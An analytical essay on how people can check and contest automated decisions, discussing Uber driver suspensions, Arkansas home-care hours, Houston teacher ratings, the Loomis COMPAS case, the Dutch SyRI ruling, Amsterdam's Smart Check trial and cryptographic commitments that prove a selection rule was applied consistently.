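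A driver has a stronger case when the data are wrong. If the driver proves that they collected 14 cancellation fees instead of 20, and Uber's rule would not have flagged someone with 14, Uber can defend the flag only by questioning its own rule. To make this case, drivers need to see the data Uber holds about them and find out what the system would have decided with the correct data. The Court of Appeal's order gave them access to the data, but the driver with a ratio of 0.35 could not find out what the system would have decided.

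Finally, a driver may have facts that the system never considered. For example, passengers may have cancelled because the police closed a road outside a stadium and they could not reach the car, and the driver could show their messages. The accusation would then be false even if every number in Uber's records were correct and its rule worked well for most drivers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

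Conditions are rarely ideal, as they acknowledge. No existing model can determine how much weight a message about a closed road deserves, so the driver has to persuade someone. The lack of any conversation with the Amsterdam drivers therefore mattered a great deal. A driver could have received Uber's complete formula and still had nobody to show the messages to. The directive's contact person and right to a review are at least meant to address this problem.

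Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the decision-maker wants to be right. Uber presumably does not want to lose honest drivers, but checking each case costs money, and a company with plenty of drivers might prefer to lose a few. Freiesleben and colleagues do not settle who should supply the evidence or who should mediate when the two sides want different things. They argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to all three kinds of evidence. This is fairly convincing for the third kind, because the GDPR gives people subject to some automated decisions a right to express their point of view. It is less convincing that the GDPR also requires decision-makers to train rival models and report how those models disagree.

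### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which a person can contest a decision once they have enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not be enough to reverse the decision. By that standard, the driver at 0.20 may have a case, because an inconsistency so close to their own record is a reason to review the decision. The disagreement between the two papers is limited, since Huang and Grote's standard is for starting a review and the other paper's is for deciding its outcome.

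Huang and Grote also note that a counterfactual can be evidence not only of a nearby error but also of discrimination, as in the earlier example of the 55-year-old borrower. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside.

A company is unlikely to volunteer such a counterfactual, and checking every possibility would take many explanations. A model might accept a white man but reject a white woman and a black man, so someone testing for bias by race and sex has to check each characteristic alone and both together. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

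Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the affected person ask the model a limited number of questions. The driver could ask what would have happened without the six duplicate cancellations, or without the night at the stadium. This lets the driver, rather than the company, choose what to have explained, and draw on things that only the driver knows. For simple data errors, though, Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the company to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

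People often don't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who cannot say which habit might have caused it. They suggest that case workers who know the system and have seen similar disputes could help. This would be expensive, although the Amsterdam drivers already had a union and a data rights organisation doing some of that work.

Questions can also reveal personal information about others or allow someone to reconstruct the model. The cancellation rule would be very easy to reconstruct. If the secret limit lies between 0 and 1, a driver could ask about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, halving the range each time. Seven answers would locate the limit to within 0.01. The judge in Amsterdam had allowed Uber to keep this number secret. Even if each driver could ask only two or three questions, drivers could pool them. An independent case worker could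 put the questions instead and pass on only whether the correct data would have changed the result.

### Whether companies owe workers an explanation

All of this requires a lot from Uber. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that some institutions owe people explanations as a moral right, whatever the law requires. On the view she adopts, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden.

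The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy". People need to have a say in the rules that govern them, plan their conduct around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in hierarchies that people cannot easily avoid. She includes private institutions that provide something so important that people have little real choice about taking part. One of her examples of a threat to this interest is a platform that automatically removes workers whose ratings fall below a certain level. Under this argument, a driver who could easily earn as much through another app has a weaker claim than one who has taken out a loan for a car to drive for Uber.

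Vredenburgh considers the objection that evidence of unfairness would do just as well. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Someone without such a parent might never have realised that the result was worth challenging, so Vredenburgh thinks people also need to know why an employer considers a test relevant.

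To keep the cost down, Vredenburgh would have institutions explain their general rules and the reasons for them, rather than give a detailed account of each decision. They would also offer free expert help in using that information. She argues that knowing a general rule is often enough to expose individual errors. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare debts assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year. Once people with irregular work knew this, they could show that their debt notices were wrong.

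That works when the mistake is in the rule, but a driver whose cancellations Uber has counted twice could read a perfect account of the rule without finding the error. They would also need their own data, and Vredenburgh's free experts would need access to it. She accepts that more personal explanations may be necessary when correcting a mistake matters more, as it seems to when someone loses their livelihood.

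Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to explanation outright. According to Huang and Grote, who group their argument with Taylor's, they argue that such a right would hold algorithms to a standard of openness that service companies, governments and even scientists do not meet. Taylor's alternative is to judge systems by their outcomes. For Uber, that might mean publishing how many suspended drivers it later reinstates, or comparing suspension rates between groups. Such figures could reveal a bad system much sooner than a series of individual disputes would, and each driver would not have to investigate the system themselves.

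The charge of a double standard is less convincing when someone loses their work. Vredenburgh points out that employers in the United Kingdom must already give reasons for a dismissal if asked, so a platform that explains a suspension is doing what human managers have long had to do. Even if Uber could show that 99% of its fraud flags were correct, a driver flagged by mistake would still need their trip records and someone with the power to restore the account.

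## Care hours, teacher ratings and a prison sentence: checking the state's calculation

A suspended Uber driver has to argue with a company, but people in the United States who lose something because of a state's software can turn to the Constitution and to state laws on how agencies make their rules. The Constitution forbids a state to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Disabled people in Arkansas, teachers in Houston and a convicted man in Wisconsin all went to court over scores they could not check. They had several complaints, but each dispute raised the question of whether the state had calculated correctly under its own rule.

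### One wrong answer in a care assessment

Suppose a state awards weekly hours of home care by points: 36 hours for 15 points or more, 24 for 10 to 14, and 12 for fewer than 10. An assessor visits a woman with diabetes and correctly records four answers, but the state's contractor has installed a version of the software that skips the question about diabetes.

| Recorded answer | Points under the state's rule | Points from the software |
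|---|---|---|
| Moving from bed to chair: full help | 5 | 5 |
| Bathing: full help | 4 | 4 |
| Dressing: some help | 3 | 3 |
| Diabetes: daily treatment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |
| Hours of care a week | 36 | 24 |

She loses 12 hours a week. She might learn from a reason statement that the state based her hours on the help she needs with moving, bathing and dressing. That is true, and it would not make her suspicious, since she may assume that the rule gives diabetes little or no weight. She would learn from a counterfactual explanation that three more points would have brought 36 hours, which sounds as if she is not ill enough. A printout of her answers would also look fine.

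To find the mistake, she needs both the answers and the rule that turns them into hours. Then she can add up the points, get 16, and ask why she is getting the hours for 12. If the rule were too long to work through on paper, she or an expert could use a working copy of the software and change one answer at a time. If removing diabetes from the answers never changes the points, the software is not counting it. She also needs time to do this before the cut takes effect, because she can't go without help in the bathroom while a court considers her case.

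This mechanism, recalculation, requires the person's inputs, the formula or working software, and time to test them. It cannot show whether 16 points *ought* to bring 36 hours of care.

### Home care in Arkansas

Nurses used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people in Arkansas received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state merged two care programmes into ARChoices and began setting the hours with an algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

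Seven people in the programme sued in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours of care a week to about 23.

The dispute revealed errors much like the one in the invented assessment. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018), Colin Lecher reported that the software vendor had mistakenly used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. The system also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. A person could hardly have discovered either error from their own letter.

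The Arkansas courts did not base their orders on these errors. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favour of the seven. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before it started using the algorithm, the Associated Press (2018) reported. This meant notice of a new rule that would apply to everyone, not a letter explaining one person's hours. Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later he repeated the order and told the department's lawyers to explain why he should not hold it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018).

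The department could not go back to relying on the nurses' judgment. A federal official wrote that week that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department adopted an emergency rule instead, and the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department had offered no evidence to justify an emergency and appeared to have got around Griffen's order by "running to the legislature", as quoted by the newspaper.

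Public notice gives people a chance to object to a rule before it affects them. If the agency publishes the full formula, notice also gives them part of what they need to recalculate their results. But an agency can announce a sound formula and still run the wrong software. To detect that, people need their own answers and a way to compare the formula's result with the software's.

### Teacher ratings in Houston

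Teachers in Houston asked for the means to check their ratings. From 2011, the school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program made by the software company SAS. The program estimated how much a teacher had added to students' test results by comparing those students' average progress with the state average for the same grade or course. The district then divided this figure by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, and used the result to sort teachers into five bands.

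Suppose a teacher's students fall 3.98 points short of the expected progress and the standard error is 2. The index is −1.99, and the teacher is rated "below" average. A shortfall of 4.02 points gives −2.01, and the rating drops to "well below". An expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between these two results. The district, however, defined teachers at −2 or lower as ineffective, aimed to keep no more than 15% of them, and judged school principals partly on whether it met this goal. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of these teachers left.

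Nobody in Houston could check the scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and it admitted that a teacher could not reproduce a score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce one either, despite seeing far more of the underlying code than any teacher could.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith refused to throw out the teachers' claim that this denied them due process. Under earlier rulings, a school district has to tell a teacher the cause of a dismissal in enough detail to show any error. Smith found that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that the teachers had no meaningful way to detect either.

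He relied on a 1982 case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers because laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory had described its methods, and the controllers could question its director. But the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and the appeal court overturned the dismissals. Houston's teachers were in much the same position, because the district had given them an overview of the rating method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of their students, but nothing that would let them repeat the calculation.

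EVAAS scores were also harder to check than a urine sample. Each teacher's score depended on how other teachers' students had done, so an error in one score could affect all the others. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". To verify one score, a teacher would need the data behind all of them, including other people's test results, so an expert bound by confidentiality would probably have to do the recalculation.

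The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but said that trade secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He thought the remedy was to stop basing such decisions on secret scores while leaving the trade secrets protected. This is a sensible division of responsibility. SAS could keep its code private, and the district, which had chosen the product, would have to find a checkable one or stop using secret scores to dismiss people.

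The teachers' other three claims failed. They argued that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, but the legal test is easy to meet, and one of their own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". He also rejected the claim that the system was too vague, because teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. Finally, the teachers claimed that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with the scores. The district denied this, and Smith found that even if it was true, it did not amount to unequal treatment under the Constitution.

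The claims that failed mostly concerned the rule itself, while the surviving claim was about the calculation of the scores. Smith drew this distinction himself. He considered a score accurate if SAS's software had calculated it correctly from the right data, and he treated whether such a score measures good teaching as a separate question.

His ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the trial never took place. Education Week (2017) reported in October that the two sides had settled. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The American Federation of Teachers said that in practice this ended such dismissals, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

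### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis had more to lose than the teachers but less success in challenging the state's calculation. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose accuracy was later matched by a formula with two inputs. COMPAS rated Loomis as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge told him that the tool had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

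Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores, because the maker, Northpointe, kept its method secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal. The report included 21 questions about his record and their answers, such as 12 previous arrests. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and argue that the scores were wrong.

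This gave Loomis at least some of his inputs, but not the formula. If he had really had 11 arrests, he could have proved it, but he would not have known whether the correction changed his score. If the software had misread a correct answer, he would have found no error in the list, as with the printout in the care example. Because the formula was secret, the two sides even disagreed about what COMPAS did. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court ruled against him on this point without establishing who was right.

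The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a COMPAS score now has to carry a written warning to the judge, covering five points:

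- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or works out the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many people from minorities as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
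- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

One judge agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief about the tool.

### Why the teachers got further than Loomis

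| | What was at stake | What the calculation did | Legal ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Daily help at home | Set the number of hours | Public notice of new rules | The judge barred the algorithm until the state adopted a proper rule |
| Houston | A job under contract | Served as a ground for dismissal | Due process | The claim could go to trial, and the district settled |
| Wisconsin | Prison or probation | Counted as one factor among several | Due process | The sentence stood, with limits and warnings for the future |

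The strength of the protection depended more on how decisive each court thought the score had been than on what people stood to lose. Loomis had the most to lose but did not get the strongest protection. The Houston district also argued that its score was only one factor, which a hearing officer was free to ignore. Given the district's targets for removing low-rated teachers, Smith found it hard to believe that any hearing officer would feel free to do so.

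The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the COMPAS score had carried little or no weight, relying on the sentencing judge's statement at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, given Loomis's record. But few judges would say that a score they should not have relied on had changed their minds, and a defendant has no records like Houston's to contradict them. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

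The warnings are a poor substitute for recalculation. Suppose two defendants each receive a score of 8 out of 10. The first score is right, but the second should have been 4 because the software misread an answer. A judge who has read the warnings may trust both scores a little less, but can't work out from them which score is wrong or how much less to trust either. The warnings do help a professional decide whether to rely on the tool at all. A judge who learns that nobody has tested COMPAS in Wisconsin has a good reason to ignore the score completely, in which case an error in it would do no harm.

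### How much disclosure American law demands

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think secrecy and complexity are smaller legal obstacles than many critics suppose. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) distinguishes "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires government to give reasons for what it does. They argue that American law demands neither in full, and that an agency can usually meet its duty to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic workings.

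Much of what happened in these cases supports them. Loomis lost without seeing the formula, and Houston defeated every challenge to the rule itself. The ruling that favoured the teachers came from a single judge at an early stage, and because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed it. In deciding what due process requires, courts also weigh the risk of a mistake and the likely value of an extra safeguard, so a teacher facing dismissal may be entitled to more protection than someone whose parking permit is late.

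But Houston had already given its teachers roughly what Coglianese and Lehr describe. The teachers knew what the scores were for and, in general, how the method worked. Smith found this inadequate because teachers could not use it to find errors in their scores. Modest disclosure can explain why the state uses a rule, but it is not enough for someone who suspects that the state has misapplied the rule to them and will lose their livelihood as a result.

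The CJEU's objection to complex formulas in CK's case makes sense when the aim is to explain a decision, but not when the aim is to check it. Few of Houston's teachers could have followed the equations, but an expert could have run them on their behalf. Smith's ruling is closer to the German judgment on SCHUFA, since both let people ask about the calculation but not about whether the method is sound.

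Recalculating a result can be inexpensive when the rule is simple. The state in the care example could print its points table on the back of each letter. For a complicated system, an agency's contract could allow an independent expert to run the software on disputed cases. The agency could also test the software before using it by entering a few invented people whose correct results it already knows. Testing one invented person with diabetes might have revealed the fault in Arkansas.

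### Whether this holds machines to a double standard

Some philosophers object that this asks more of software than anyone asks of people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan review evidence that people are often opaque too, and worry that critics of algorithms overestimate how well human decision-makers can explain their decisions. They think a justification should give ordinary practical reasons, such as what the decision-maker believed and wanted to achieve. They see no need for an account of an algorithm's inner workings, since nobody expects a judge to describe what happened in their brain.

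Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, the demand that they be more transparent is mistaken.

The cases partly support this objection. The Arkansas nurses had no formula, and two of them might have awarded the same person different hours without being able to say why. This is presumably part of why the federal government insisted on an objective method. The sentencing judge in Wisconsin could not prove that COMPAS had made no difference, and people had to take the judge's word for it. Replacing an algorithm with human discretion may make decisions impossible to check.

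Hill replies that critics are worried that machines are opaque in a very different way from people, and need not be complaining that machines lack some transparency people have. A nurse who awarded a woman with diabetes too few care hours might have forgotten or underestimated the diabetes, and the woman could raise it at the next visit. She would be unlikely to guess that a contractor had installed the wrong version of a program. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and identify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

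Software also repeats its mistakes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in American government, points out that when one of thousands of human officials has a peculiar bias, correcting one decision on appeal does little for the system as a whole. But a fault in shared software affects everyone with the same condition, so one successful check can help hundreds of people, which makes checking software more useful than checking a single nurse.

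The charge that algorithms are held to a double standard is weakest when the demand is to recheck a calculation. When a human clerk works out a tax bill, the taxpayer can ask for the figures and check the sum, and nobody considers this unreasonable. The care rule and EVAAS are calculations too, and each has a correct result under the state's own method. Zerilli and colleagues have a stronger point about the parts of a decision that require judgement, such as how much weight a court should give to public safety.

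### When an explanation makes people less likely to appeal

Courts risk judging explanations by how people feel about them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation. Participants then rated their trust in the process and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

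People who got an explanation were more confident that the process was reliable, averaging 4.22 compared with 2.82 for those who didn't. They were also less inclined to appeal, with an average intention of 4.46 after an account of how the AI worked and 4.33 after an account of how it had reached its recommendation, compared with 5.26 without an explanation. The researchers attribute the added trust mainly to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

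Fewer appeals are welcome if the rulings are right, since hopeless appeals waste everyone's time and money. But people also use appeals to correct mistakes, so a useful explanation would discourage appeals only when the ruling is right and encourage them when it is wrong. The release reports no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, ten of them because of an error, and all of them mean to appeal. If an explanation persuades a fifth of each group to give up, it prevents 18 pointless appeals but leaves two people with wrong rulings they would otherwise have challenged.

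Neither kind of explanation in the experiment seems designed to do that. The woman in the care example might well feel respected by a clear, courteous explanation of how the state sets hours and decide not to appeal, even though her total still doesn't account for her diabetes. An agency that measured success by the number of complaints would count her as satisfied.

The participants were also only imagining a ruling. Someone who has lost a home or custody of a child may react differently, and there is little evidence about such people. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI had affected the people whose cases it helped to sort, advise on or decide in the British justice system. The evaluations it reviewed relied mostly on the staff who operated the tools and their own estimates of the time they had saved.

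## Choosing whom to investigate for welfare fraud: when publishing the rule may defeat it

The people in Arkansas, Houston and Wisconsin at least knew that a score had counted against them. Someone whom a government computer picks out for a fraud investigation may never find out. Officials have a reason to keep the selection rule secret, because people who are cheating could use it to try to avoid suspicion. But secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the state may single people out in this way, or whether it applied the same rule to everyone. The Netherlands has tried both a secret system and an unusually open one, and neither lasted.

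### A secret system in a Dutch court

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. A law that took effect in 2014 let municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and others combine their records. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law listed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and pensions, and the court found it hard to imagine personal data that fell outside them.

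A processing agency first replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each suspicious circumstance, more for rarer ones, and marked a case as a potential hit if the total reached a cut-off. The agency then restored the names in those cases, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided who deserved investigation. The government could keep a "risk report" on such a person for two years. People could ask whether there was a report on them, but the law did not require anyone to notify them.

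Several civil rights groups, a trade union confederation and two individuals sued the State. The State refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators that earned points or the data used in each project, because people could then adjust their behaviour. It also asked the court to accept that SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court said it had no way to check this.

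On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An intrusion into private life has to be proportionate, and the judges could not see how the inspectorate had tested its indicators or how the model combined them. They also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. The court did not object to the aim of fighting welfare fraud, which the State had put at between half a billion and a billion euros, a figure nobody disputed. It also did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves.

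The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas. The court saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the State had dealt with that risk. The analysts' review did not reassure the court, because the analysts also made their final selection in secret.

The judgment leaves some room for secret models. The law failed because it provided neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". One such safeguard might have been an independent review of each project before it began. SyRI had only an advisory group. Its advice did not bind the minister, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

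### What a cheat could learn

Under Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for gaming, publishing an indicator does the most harm when people can fake it. In 2005 a Dutch project called Waterproof compared water use with the living situations of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Suppose a couple claims two single-person benefits by pretending that one of them lives in an empty flat. If the government announces that it will investigate any home using less than 10 cubic metres of water a year, the couple can leave a tap running in the flat to avoid suspicion while they continue to cheat.

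Other indicators concern things that people can correct. One example in the parliamentary papers on SyRI was a welfare recipient who had reported savings to the tax authority but not to the welfare office. If the government announces that it compares the two sets of records, some people will declare their savings, and the office can pay them the correct amount without an investigation. Disclosure still has a drawback, because others may withdraw the money and hide it.

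Amsterdam's later system considered whether an applicant had applied for or received welfare before, which applicants cannot change. The most a cheat could learn from this criterion is that having no such history makes a check less likely. Honest applicants could learn that the city treats past poverty as a possible warning sign, and object.

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, the philosopher Paul de Laat (2017) draws a related distinction between rating something and predicting it. He notes that hotel owners who know what guests rate will clean their rooms more thoroughly, which is what a rating site wants. Some may also buy favourable reviews, which the site has to guard against. By contrast, a fraud indicator such as water use only helps to predict fraud.

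The danger of gaming justified less secrecy than the State wanted. The State could have published how many of the people SyRI flagged had committed fraud, because cheats could not have used that figure to work out what to fake. It could also have told people about a risk report after the investigation ended. Hayes (2020) argues in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations* that other duties can outweigh the duty to be transparent but cannot erase it. On this view, a good reason to hide the water threshold does not excuse the State from disclosing how often its system is wrong.

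### Amsterdam tries to do it openly

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers already made that choice, but more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and applicants may have to wait longer for their money. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

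The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a readable model that adds up a contribution from each input, much as SCHUFA's table does. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for them. Applicants who scored above 0.56 faced further investigation.

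When journalists from the newspaper Trouw, MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. The journalists could then invent an applicant and see what score Smart Check would give. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had spent more than a year fighting for similar material in other investigations.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, objected. In response, the city reduced the number of inputs and removed age, but in March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) described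 the council's contribution as valuable input on the design, but its summary did not mention the call to stop.

### Four ways to measure a wrongful flag

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' decisions. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

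| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share it flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those it flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. Flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

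That choice leaves innocent people facing unequal risks when faulty applications are more common in one group than in another. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of the other have done nothing wrong, and the model wrongly flags 10% of everyone in each group. The groups bear the same overall burden of wrongful flags, but an innocent person has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 25% chance in the second.

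In the city's test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of the past cases it learned from. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more to cases that had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

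Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that this might not protect people who belonged to several groups at once. The corrected model could still treat migrant women unfairly, for example, and the city would struggle to detect it.

### The live test

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The journalists also found a bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

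Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. It had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own tests had found them biased too. A former developer of Smart Check told the Pulitzer Center that this was "a bit like no decision". The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

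The city could read Smart Check's formula, but it learned how the model would treat different groups of new applicants only by counting the mistakes. Outsiders could see from the formula what the model used, and they were able to confirm the bias because the city was willing to run their tests. Nothing in the journalists' account suggests that gaming caused the failure. This is weak evidence that an open fraud model is safe, though, because the trial lasted only a few months and few applicants are likely to have studied the model.

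Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought that all the testing had hidden the political question of what kind of profiling the city considered justified. The city had told the council about Smart Check only in the month the trial was due to start, after years of development.

### Checking people at random

In 2024 Amsterdam planned another trial, which would add random checks to the ones officials make when something looks suspicious. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council, explains that officials hoped to learn whether bias influenced their usual choices.

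Random selection largely avoids gaming, because nobody can change their behaviour to escape a fair draw. However, it leads officials to investigate many honest people. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 100 random checks would find about three frauds.

A person chosen at random may still doubt that the draw was fair. Kroll points out that publishing the software would not settle this, because a computer may take its random numbers from things like the exact time or the movements of a mouse. Nobody can recreate those conditions later to check that the software chose a particular person, so an official could add someone out of spite and blame the computer.

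### Sealing the rule and proving the result

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agency to prove that it followed the same rule in every case without revealing the rule. The paper applies the method to the American lottery for immigrant visas, but it would also work for choosing whom to investigate for welfare fraud.

Suppose an agency gives applications secret risk points. It checks a random 5% of those with fewer than 30 points and a random 50% of the rest. It could then proceed as follows:

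1. The agency writes down its rule, a secret random number called a seed, and a numbered list of all the files. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to them, which works like a sealed envelope. Software combines the documents with a long random key to produce a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the documents from the string, and the agency cannot later substitute different documents that match it.
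2. Someone outside the agency then draws another number in public, for example with numbered balls. The agency adds it to the seed. Because the agency has already sealed its seed, it cannot choose one that would lead to the results it wants.
3. The agency uses the sum to calculate a draw between 00 and 99 for every file, and applies its rule.
4. For each file, the agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed rule, seed and data, together with the public number, lead to the announced result. The proof reveals nothing else about them.
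5. The applicant, or a union or journalist acting for them, checks the proof with publicly available software.

If the secret seed is 4,711 and the public number is 2,308, their sum is 7,019. In a simple illustration, the sum is multiplied by the file number, and the last two digits of the result are the draw. File 58 gives 407,102, so its draw is 02. A real system would need a much stronger formula, because anyone could work backwards from this one.

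| File | Secret risk points | Draw | The agency checks the file if the draw is below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 10 | 02 | 05 | Check |
| 59 | 10 | 21 | 05 | No check |
| 60 | 35 | 40 | 50 | Check |
| 61 | 35 | 59 | 50 | No check |

If an official wanted to investigate the person in file 59 anyway, the agency could not produce a valid proof that the rule had selected them. The official also could not quietly spare a friend in file 60, because the agency must publish a proof for every file, including those it does not check. Sealing the numbered list also matters, because an official who knew the draws could otherwise give an unpopular applicant the number 58.

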